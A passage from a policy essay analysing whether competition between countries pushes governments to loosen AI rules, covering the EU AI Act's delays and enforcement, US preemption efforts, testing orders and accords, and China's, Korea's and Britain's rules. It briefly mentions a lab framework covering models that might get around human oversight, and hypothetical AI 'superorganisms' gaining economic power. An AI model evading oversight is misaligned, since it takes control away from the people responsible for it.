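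This is a serious argument, but B can use it too. If each government believes that its own leadership is safer, both drop their rules and neither becomes more likely to lead. With d at 0.04, the chance of a catastrophe rises by the full 8 percentage points. The argument also assumes that the winner will become careful once it is ahead, but a lead of a few months may not leave much time for that.

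### The assumptions behind the case

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if leads last, rules slow development considerably, and greater speed improves security. In the two-country game, V is small if a lead soon disappears, q is small if rules cause little delay, and dL is large if speed creates new dangers.

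Abiri's evidence that leads fade comes mostly from 2024. On a website where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 over the course of 2024, but many leading models were scoring near the maximum by then, so the test could no longer distinguish them well. Abiri is right that rivals copy most advances within months, but the gap has not closed, and later measurements put American companies about seven months ahead on average.

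People who share Aschenbrenner's view could accept all this, because they expect a short lead to matter only at the end, when AI begins to improve itself rapidly. If they are right, V could be enormous, though no record of past leads can settle whether such a moment will come. A government that considers permanent defeat as bad as a catastrophe would set V equal to L. It would then drop its rules whenever doing so raised its chance of leading (q) by more than it raised the chance of a catastrophe (d). If d were 0.02, a q of 0.03 would be enough.

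On the second assumption, Abiri cites cases in which regulators sped up approvals. Britain's financial regulator lets companies test new products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent. The median time the US Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a series of reforms. Both cases show that better procedures make regulation faster, but not that a company with rules moves faster than one without any. Abiri also acknowledges a failure, the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. The better reason to doubt that safety rules slow AI much is that testing costs little compared with training a leading model.

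The fear of falling behind also depends on the rival having no rules. China has required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023, and Baidu had to hold back ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. Most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks. A Lawfare article accepts that heavy-handed rules can hold back a fast-moving industry, but disputes that American rules would be unilateral disarmament while China races freely. If B has rules of its own, A can keep similar ones without giving B the full advantage of q. But China's assessments do more to control political content than to prevent catastrophes, so they slow its companies without lowering d much.

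Abiri objects to the third assumption, arguing that speed gives adversaries new weapons. In the near term, these include hacking and large-scale false information, and later, help with biological weapons. Eventually, developers might hurry to release systems that nobody can control. If rivals can copy an ability within months, a country that rushes to develop it will soon face others that have it too.

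A lead of months can be valuable because a country whose engineers are the first to have a model that finds software flaws can repair its own systems before others attack them. A rule that delays only public release would preserve this advantage, but one that also forbade internal use would remove it. The security argument is therefore much stronger against bans on use than against tests before release.

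If the original figures in the two-country game are right, a country acting alone would lose 50 by keeping its rules and 40 by dropping them. Abiri's conclusion that the only way to win the race is to stay out of it would then be bad advice for that country. If q is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the country would lose only 30 by keeping its rules and still lose 40 by dropping them. It should then keep them even though its rival has none, as long as its restraint still makes a catastrophe less likely.

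## How strict rules can spread abroad instead of being dropped

When a country with a large market sets a strict rule for products sold there, foreign companies may redesign their products to comply and then find it cheaper to sell the same version everywhere. Those products then meet the rule even in countries that never adopted it, which is the reverse of a race to the bottom.

The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in the 1990s, after California's strict limits on car exhaust. Carmakers had to build cleaner cars to sell there. Vogel also noticed that this could change what companies wanted from their own governments. German carmakers already made cleaner cars for the American market, so they had reason to support strict limits in Europe, where many of their competitors would have to catch up.

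Anu Bradford, a law professor, described the European version in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules abroad because companies that want the EU market apply them elsewhere too. Bradford's theory has five conditions:

- The market is so large that companies don't want to lose it.
- The government has the expertise and the powers to enforce its rules.
- It is willing to make stricter rules than other governments.
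- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as sales to consumers. Investors can take their money elsewhere, but 450 million Europeans won't emigrate to buy a different product.
- Companies can't cheaply make one version for the strict market and another for everyone else.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, explain that a company facing a new EU rule can leave the EU, sell a compliant version everywhere, or keep two versions. Suppose an AI company earns $20 million a year in the EU and $80 million elsewhere, and complying with the rule costs $2 million. Selling the compliant version abroad would lose it $3 million, perhaps because the model refuses some requests that customers want it to accept. Keeping a second version would cost $5 million. The company is left with $95 million if it sells one version everywhere, $93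 million if it keeps two, and $80 million if it leaves, so it sells the compliant version everywhere and the rule spreads. If the compliant version lost it $10 million abroad, it would keep two versions. It would leave the EU only if the loss abroad and the cost of a second version were each more than $18 million.

### How well AI fits the conditions

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote before ChatGPT existed, when the AI Act was still a draft. They expected parts of the Act to spread, especially its rules for high-risk systems such as AI in medical devices and software that manages workers. Nobody can check that forecast yet, because the EU has postponed those rules until December 2027 or later, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Siegmann and Anderljung also noted that lawmakers might add special duties for general-purpose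 models, which the draft lacked. Lawmakers did add them, and these duties are now the best test of whether the Act's rules spread abroad.

The EU market has been large enough to keep the leading American developers interested. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and Euronews (2025) quotes its complaint that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

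None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list. Most of their best models are open-weight, and a company that gives its model away may have few European sales to lose. So the EU's market probably gives it less influence over Chinese companies than over American ones, although American politicians who want fewer rules worry mainly about China.

For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring these duties. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. A company that earns a fifth of its income in the EU would lose more from exclusion than from the fine. But the Commission still depends on companies for much of its information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI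 Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter warning that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

The EU also needs the political will to use these powers against American companies. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A government may defend its companies against a foreign rule instead of copying the rule.

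### Can a developer make a separate model for Europe?

Whether a developer applies a strict European rule elsewhere depends on what the rule changes. If it forbids certain training material, the developer may need to train a second model for other markets, which is slow and expensive. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking", because the two versions separate early in development and the company must then maintain both. If the rule only requires a chatbot to refuse some requests or identify itself as a machine, the developer can add a filter or a label and switch it off for users outside Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung thought labels might spread anyway, since they cost little and removing them elsewhere might look dishonest.

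Tests and documents are even harder to confine to one market. A test for dangerous abilities gives the same information about a model wherever the developer sells it, and anyone can read a published report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, serves as both the safety policy that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary that the EU code calls for. METR (2025) has published a sample policy that marks which passages come from the EU code and which from the Californian law, so other developers can also write one document for both.

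Companies had written such policies before either law applied, so the Brussels effect may explain only part of this. Anthropic has had one since 2023 and described the frameworks in the EU code as building on it. Applying the code everywhere therefore takes the company little extra effort, and it would probably have done much of what the code requires without the EU. Legal requirements may matter more later. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic argued that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified.

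Some companies have kept products out of Europe or released them there late. Meta withheld an advanced model, and Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. A permanent withdrawal stops the rule from spreading, but a delay only makes Europeans wait longer for the product if the company then sells the compliant version everywhere.

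### How companies responded to one European duty

The AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including an open-source one, to publish a summary of the material used to train it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The Commission published the official form on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026).

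Seven months later, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found that the leading developers OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published summaries on the form. They assessed five summaries from other developers, and all but Microsoft's met their standard. Small open-source teams wrote some of the best ones, so the work involved can't explain why much richer companies published none. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that those companies wanted to reveal as little as possible to competitors and the public while the Commission could not yet fine them.

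Companies began to comply as the enforcement date approached. By about July 2026, the blogger Kieran Maynard had found summaries for 11 models from seven developers. They included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, even though Meta had refused to sign the code. In early August, the Dublin research group AIAL assessed 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here!* and counted 20 models that still lacked one. AIAL may have searched more thoroughly than Maynard, so the true increase could be smaller, but the timing suggests the threat of fines mattered.

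The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 went to companies that had published no detailed summary and had not joined informal talks (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*), so AIAL's count of 20 missing summaries was probably too low. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

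Besides leaving the EU, selling one version or selling two, companies could keep selling in Europe and ignore the duty until the Commission could punish them, and many foreign companies did. Even companies that published summaries often left out the most useful information. The form includes a question about which websites a developer collected text from, but AIAL found that no developer had named specific sites. A writer who suspects that a company copied her website therefore can't find out from its summary. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, adds that summaries of this kind don't show how or why developers chose their data.

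### Whether governments adopt the same rule

A company that follows a strict rule everywhere may be at a disadvantage at home against competitors that don't sell where the rule applies. It then has a reason to ask its own government to apply the rule to those competitors too. Siegmann and Anderljung note that some large technology companies argued for an American equivalent of the GDPR after the EU adopted it.

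AI companies are divided over such rules. Anthropic supported SB 53 and wants Congress to set similar transparency rules nationwide, but it says it has long wanted a national law, so the EU may have had little influence on its position. xAI is fighting California's AB 2013, which requires public summaries of training data much as the EU does. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 xAI asked an appeals court to reverse a judge's refusal to block the law while the case continues. A company that already writes summaries for the EU would lose little by writing them for California too, but one that hopes to avoid both requirements has good reason to resist.

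California passed AB 2013 in September 2024, a few months after the EU adopted the AI Act. This fits the forecast of Siegmann and Anderljung, who had named California as a likely place for EU rules to enter American law. They also warned that it is hard to tell whether one government has copied another or both have reacted to the same problem. Californian politicians had their own reasons to worry about training data, because many of the writers and artists who complained about it live there.

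The evidence is stronger for privacy law. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) cites a study that found many countries outside Europe had moved towards EU standards as their governments tried to keep access to the EU market. ITIF objects that people in those countries had no vote on the rules and that the rules may not suit them. A copied law also does not always change much in practice. More than a dozen countries adopted versions of the EU's 1985 law on faulty products, but Siegmann and Anderljung point out that the EU law led to few court cases even within the EU.

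### What rules tied to sales don't reach

Siegmann and Anderljung thought the Act's bans were unlikely to change what companies sell abroad, though they might slightly influence opinion there. A company that complies with a testing duty can sell the tested product in other countries, but one that complies with a ban stops selling the product in Europe and has no compliant version to sell elsewhere. Rules like those Shulman discussed are therefore the least likely to spread through the market.

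The EU can still affect some of what companies do elsewhere. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), companies outside the EU must follow the Act if the results of their AI affect people inside it. A developer that trains a model in Texas has to publish a summary of its training data if it sells the model in Paris, but not if it never offers the model in the EU. The Act also exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes.

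A company's internal use of its models is a partial exception. OpenAI's framework covers models released to outsiders, but covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. Selling in Europe also exposes a company to pressure from the Commission. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents they had had and what they had changed as a result. A company with no European customers would have much less reason to answer.

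Suppose the company in the earlier example does all its work with a superorganism and would earn half as much without one. If the EU refused to buy from companies that use superorganisms, the company would keep $80 million by leaving Europe but only $50 million by giving up the superorganism. It might hire a separate workforce to serve Europeans, but the superorganism would keep working for everyone else. The EU could also ban imports that superorganisms had made, but customs officers can't tell who designed a car or a medicine by inspecting it.

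Rapid growth in the other country's economy would also make a ban less likely to spread abroad, because the EU's influence would shrink further. In this example, if the company's income outside Europe grew tenfold and its European income stayed the same, Europe's share would fall from 20 per cent to 2.4 per cent, and the company could leave at little cost. A ban would also be unlikely to spread this way to a superorganism that works for a foreign army, because it has no European customers to lose.

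## Whether governments have loosened AI rules because of rivals

In 2025 and 2026 the EU postponed a large part of its AI Act, and the US federal government repeatedly tried to stop American states from regulating AI. EU and US officials said they were worried about competition. Shulman's argument predicts something like this, although he was considering much more drastic rules. But governments weaken rules for many reasons, and officials may cite foreign rivals because they are a convenient justification.

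### What would count as evidence

A government that drops a testing requirement and says it has to keep up with China may mean it, but there may also be other reasons. Companies may have lobbied against the requirement, the regulator may not have been ready to apply it, or voters may have elected a party that had always opposed it.

The case that rivalry led a government to loosen its AI rules is strong if the government acted after a rival had loosened its own rules or pulled ahead, gave competition as its reason, and had no other motive that explains the decision as well. The choice of rules is also evidence, because a government that feared falling behind would be expected to weaken the rules that slow AI down most, and one that had run out of time to postpone the rules that nobody was ready to follow.

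Looking only at rules that governments have loosened misses some effects of rivalry. Fear of a rival may also keep a government from adopting a rule in the first place, so laws that governments planned and then shelved matter too.

### The EU's postponement

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that members approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted it on 29 June. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending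 the AI Act* (2026).

The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software used in education or migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

Competition was one of the stated reasons. In the Council's announcement, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) published as *Artificial Intelligence*, a Cypriot minister called the law a step towards a more competitive Europe. The announcement traces the policy to a 2024 report on Europe's weak competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister. European leaders called for a "simplification revolution" on 8 November that year, more than two months before Donald Trump returned to office and revoked his predecessor's AI rules. The EU's campaign therefore can't have begun as a response to American deregulation, though it could have been a response to America's faster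 growth.

The rules were also not ready. The Act sets broad requirements, and companies rely on technical standards for the details of how to meet them. In *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt explains that these standards didn't yet exist and that member states were late in appointing the authorities to enforce the rules. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich, quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, considered the 2026 deadline practically impossible to meet.

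The Commission's first proposal supports this explanation. It would have applied the rules to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or similar help were available, and no later than December 2027. A government that wanted to escape the rules because of foreign competition would have had little reason to link them to standards, since finishing the standards early would have brought the rules into force sooner.

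Lobbying probably mattered too. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) says the industry group has led calls to simplify the Act since early 2025. Another group, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates instead of dates that depended on standards. The final law contains the dates this second group requested. However, those were already the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, and member governments also wanted fixed dates.

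The American government pressed for changes too. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), a report from the Financial Times, describes European officials who feared that Trump might start a trade war or cut off weapons and intelligence to Ukraine. A senior official said that the EU had been discussing changes to the Act with his administration. This pressure from a more powerful country differs from the competition in Shulman's argument, because the officials feared American retaliation and would have feared it even if the AI Act had not slowed Europe's growth.

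The choice of rules suggests that growth was not the main concern. Niestadt reports that the Commission expected its changes to save companies up to €429.5 million a year, about 0.002 per cent of the EU's output. More than half of the saving would have come from removing companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI. The delay would have saved between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission didn't prepare a separate assessment of the proposal's effects, saying the changes were technical. Its figures leave out products that companies might have abandoned because of the rules, so the true benefit could be larger.

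The duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to the leading developers, stayed on schedule, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce them in August 2026. Lawmakers also rejected some of the Commission's proposals. They kept the requirement that companies register systems they judge not to be high-risk, according to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*. The Commission wanted to give existing image and text generators until February 2027 to start marking their output as artificial, but lawmakers moved the deadline up to December 2026.

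From 2 December 2026, the same law also bans the sale in the EU of AI systems meant to create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or material showing child sexual abuse. The ban also covers systems that could foreseeably be used this way if their makers haven't taken reasonable precautions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to a scandal over xAI's chatbot, Grok. So lawmakers who were easing the Act partly to please Washington were still willing to add a rule aimed at an American product. The ban protects people from serious harm and hardly slows Europe's economic growth, so governments should be least likely to loosen this kind of rule because of rivals.

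Critics disagree about how much protection the EU gave up. Amnesty International and consumer groups consider the loss serious. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much, calls the changes mostly cosmetic in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says the EU only gained time. If the EU postpones the rules again once the standards are ready, a lack of standards will no longer explain the delay, and rivalry or lobbying will seem more likely.

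### The American campaign against state laws

In January 2025, as one of his first acts in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI, which had required AI companies to report basic safety information to the government. Days later, Trump told officials to change any policies that might hold back AI development. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race".

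American officials have openly cited rivalry as the reason for loosening AI rules. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, a critique of this policy, collects some of their statements. Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A country in the two-country game makes the same comparison when it decides whether to drop its rules.

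The timing of Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI fits a change of government better than a reaction to China. The Republican party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, and Trump carried it out on the day DeepSeek released R1, a week before the model's success alarmed American investors. China hadn't loosened its own rules by then. Republicans may have made their promise because they feared China, but they also objected to the order as a burden on business and a threat to free speech.

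The federal government then turned to the states, which had passed about 100 AI measures by July 2025. Its attempts to override them have mostly failed:

- In the summer of 2025, Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.
- That autumn, Trump asked Congress to override state laws through the annual defence bill, so that "nobody will ever be able to compete with America". Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) describes how members of his own party objected, and the attempt failed.
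- In December 2025 he signed an executive order, White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gives American "dominance" as its purpose. He told the attorney general to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened states that had "onerous" laws with the loss of some federal broadband money.
- In March 2026 the White House proposed a national standard. Republicans hoped to attach it to bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.
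- In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that none of this had become a statute by late November. An executive order can direct federal officials, but generally only Congress and the courts can override a state law.

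Competition with China was a constant theme of this campaign, but companies had their own reasons to support it. Alan Butler runs a privacy organisation and opposes the federal plans. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025), he points out that technology companies have complained about differing state laws since California's voters passed a privacy law in 2020. He also says that AI companies put hundreds of millions of dollars into political campaign groups in 2025. Regardless of what China does, a company that sells in all 50 states saves money by following only one set of rules.

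The administration's policy on chips also makes rivalry a less convincing explanation. In December 2025, the month of Trump's order against state AI laws, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials had approved sales of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia later stopped H200 shipments to China. America's advantage in compute is probably worth months of its lead, while the state laws delay developers by days. A government that put the race first would be expected to put more effort into guarding the chips than into fighting the laws. Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but both the sales and the effort to block state laws have had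 support from companies that profit from them.

Congress heard the argument about China many times and still refused to override the states' AI rules. Members could refuse and still worry about China. Several wanted tighter limits on chip sales, which let a government respond to a rival without giving up its own rules.

One state, Colorado, did loosen its rules. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI law with one based mainly on notifying people. xAI and the federal Justice Department had challenged the original law in court, but no court had yet ruled. The Justice Department's suit was part of a campaign that Trump justified by competition with China, so rivalry may have contributed indirectly. But Colorado's politicians were responding to the lawsuits and to local complaints about cost, and nothing suggests that they were comparing their state with China.

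### Federal testing after Claude Mythos

In spring 2026 the federal government began to move toward stricter rules. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, officials worried about how quickly people might use such a model to exploit software flaws. According to The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, the administration considered requiring government clearance before companies could release some of the most capable models. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared this to approving new drugs.

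Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked parts of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he changed his mind after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The version he signed on 2 June asks developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026). The arrangement is voluntary and does not require developers to obtain licences.

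The revision of Trump's executive order on collaboration with AI developers is the best American evidence that rivalry weakens rules. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains that Trump withdrew the first version amid concerns that it could make the United States less competitive. Within two weeks, the government cut one safeguard by two thirds. That safeguard would have delayed releases, so it is the kind of rule that rivalry would be expected to weaken. Lobbying explains the change equally well, because the people who raised the concern about competition included those whose releases would have been delayed.

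Even so, the signed order left the United States with more oversight than before. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls it the administration's first direct involvement in testing leading models before release, with secret tests run by the National Security Agency. The administration disliked regulation but acted because of a new danger, then did less because it worried about competition.

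Similarly, in an accord signed with Trump on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to monitor their models, set up internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and have board members oversee the work. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump called this "self-policing", and the signatories thought it might make sense to turn the promises into law only "over time".

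The accord contained no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to form the teams, hire the auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract.

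### The elections and a proposed ban

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice. Because politicians in a democracy need votes, voters who dislike AI can push them towards stricter rules even while a rival country is catching up.

The effect on legislation is already visible. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, put stricter duties on the largest developers than California's SB 53 does. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) lists outside audits every six months, which SB 53 does not require, and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

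Since the election, Trahan has been rewriting their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. She also wants audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate where even the head of a technology industry group said he wanted consistent rules across the country and that overriding state laws was not a goal in itself.

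Some politicians want to go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause the development of advanced AI. It would also outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems with certain traits that might lead to it. The bill is the closest proposal in Congress to the kind of ban Shulman discussed, because the United States would give up a technology that might greatly increase its output and military power.

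The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to proceed, and at least 259 in the House, where overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes if every member votes. Many Democrats might also vote against it. But its introduction shows that legislators can still propose such a ban despite competition with China. If Congress passed it while Chinese companies continued their work, what happened in the following years would test Shulman's prediction far better than any law has so far.

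### What China has kept and what it has put off

China had binding national rules on AI before the United States or the EU did. The first, which Wu dates to March 2022 in *Techno-Federalism*, cover the systems that recommend content to users. The government followed them with rules on AI-generated images and sound and, in 2023, on chatbots. Wu explains that the Communist Party wants to control information, make the country technologically self-sufficient and keep AI's output in line with "socialist core values".

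China kept adding AI rules after Trump revoked Biden's AI order in 2025. Since September 2025, it has required companies to label AI-generated content. A revised cybersecurity law that mentions AI safety took effect in January 2026, and regulators have proposed rules for companion chatbots. If governments were loosening their rules in response to one another, China should have loosened its own after the American change.

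China has been more cautious about rules that might slow its companies down. The 2023 draft of its chatbot rules would have made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of everything their systems produced, which no developer could have guaranteed. The final version, three months later, required companies only to take effective steps to improve accuracy. It also exempted systems that companies don't offer to the public, so developers could keep building and using models internally. The government's yearly plans for legislation mentioned a general AI law in 2023 and 2024, but not in 2025.

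Fear of falling behind the United States, which had just produced ChatGPT and restricted China's access to advanced chips, could explain these decisions. So could a weak domestic economy and objections from Chinese companies and legal scholars. Chinese officials rarely publish their disagreements, so the causes are harder to separate than in Europe. Wu argues that technology companies influence regulators in both China and the United States, often by playing local governments off against each other, and that each country's rules also respond to the other's.

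China's choices suggest that a government's willingness to give up a rule depends on what the rule protects. The Party considers political control essential, so it has kept the censorship rules even though they delayed products such as Baidu's chatbot. It could put off a general AI safety law because that law protects something it values less or can protect in other ways. The same may be true elsewhere, in which case Shulman's argument would apply least to bans that governments see as necessary for their own survival.

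### South Korea, Japan and Britain

South Korea has kept its AI rules, but the fines for breaking them are small. The broad AI law it passed in December 2024 has rules for AI used in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring, requires labels on generated content, and sets safety duties for the largest models. The government wants the country to become one of the world's three leading AI powers, yet it let the law take effect in January 2026, a year after the United States had loosened its own rules. It promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year, and the highest fine after that will be 30 million won, about $20,000.

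Japan had no strict AI law to loosen and chose a light one from the beginning. In May 2025, its parliament passed an act to promote AI that lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but includes no fines. Ministers argued that Japan was behind other countries in developing and using AI. This is a competitive reason, but Japan has also long preferred guidance to penalties in regulating technology.

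Britain is a better example of a government holding back. The Labour party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that its ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The bill had still not reached Parliament at the start of 2026. The delay followed a change in American policy, but a lack of time and disagreements over copyright may also have contributed.

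If Britain is typical, rivalry may do more to prevent new rules than to remove old ones. A government can easily shelve a bill, because few people notice when it does nothing. To repeal a law, it has to win a vote and answer to the people the law protects.

### A race to the bottom, a delay or both

The table lists the main changes in chronological order. "Stricter" includes rules that took effect on schedule, even if a government had adopted them earlier.

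| Date | Where | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | United States | Trump revokes Biden's safety reporting duties | Looser |
| May 2025 | Japan | Parliament passes an AI law without fines | Slightly stricter |
| September 2025 | China | Companies must label AI-generated content | Stricter |
| December 2025 | United States | Trump orders officials to challenge state laws | Looser |
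| January 2026 | California | SB 53 takes effect | Stricter |
| January 2026 | South Korea | AI law takes effect, at first without fines | Stricter |
| May 2026 | Colorado | A notification law replaces the 2024 act | Looser |
| June 2026 | United States | Trump sets up voluntary testing before release | Slightly stricter |
| July 2026 | EU | High-risk duties move to 2027 and 2028 | Looser for now |
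| August 2026 | EU | Commission can enforce duties on general-purpose models | Stricter |
| September 2026 | United States | Six companies promise audits and oversight | Slightly stricter |
| October 2026 | California | New laws set up a process for approving AI auditors | Stricter |
| December 2026 | EU | Ban on sexual deepfake systems takes effect | Stricter |

The table shows governments both tightening and loosening AI rules, not a race to the bottom. After the American change in January 2025, China, South Korea and California all made their rules stricter. The EU loosened some of its rules, but missing standards explain its delay better than rivalry does.

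Rivalry still seems to have weakened or delayed some AI rules. It probably helped to shorten the American testing period, delay the British bill and give European leaders a reason to simplify their laws, though lobbying could account for part of each change. None of these governments has abandoned AI regulation, and several have become stricter as models have become more dangerous.

The record is only weak evidence against Shulman's argument. The rules in the table cost little and economies are growing at ordinary rates, so under his argument, governments should face little pressure to drop them. The record is stronger evidence against people who use his reasoning to claim that even light rules can't survive international competition.

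None of these changes tests a ban on superorganisms. Nobody can yet emulate a human brain, and none of the laws described here limits how many copies of a model a company may run, whether the copies may share aims, or when the company may delete them. Existing bans, such as the EU's ban on sexual deepfake systems, forbid uses that add little to an economy, and none would have stopped OpenAI's 10,000 agents from working on the equations of fluid motion.

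## How a leading country's values spread

Shulman argued that a government that keeps its ban may still lose, because the unrestricted country can spread its own values as it grows stronger. Values here include what people want, what they consider right and how they think a country should be run. A growing country can spread them in four ways:

- It gains a larger share of the world's resources and uses them for its own aims.
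- Other countries imitate it because it seems to be succeeding.
- It exports technology that carries its values, such as a chatbot that avoids certain political subjects.
- It forces other countries to change, by threats or by war.

Any of these can happen without the others. For example, if country B allows superorganisms and country A bans them, most of the world's computers may end up running superorganisms even though nobody in A has changed their mind.

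### What countries compete for

In the comments under *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Rohin Shah said he didn't expect one company to take over an economy, because laws already stop companies from gaining too much power. Wei Dai replied that countries have such laws partly because monopolies waste resources, and a wasteful economy loses ground to others. If copies of one AGI could run every company without this waste, he argued, competition between countries would favour repealing the laws. He added that many people also fear concentrated power itself, and Shah thought this fear was the main reason for the laws.

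Shah then asked what countries were competing on. An inefficient company goes bankrupt, but he saw nothing in peacetime that makes an inefficient country disappear. Its voters might choose a new government. In that case, governments would be competing to please voters, which Shah thought probably wasn't too risky.

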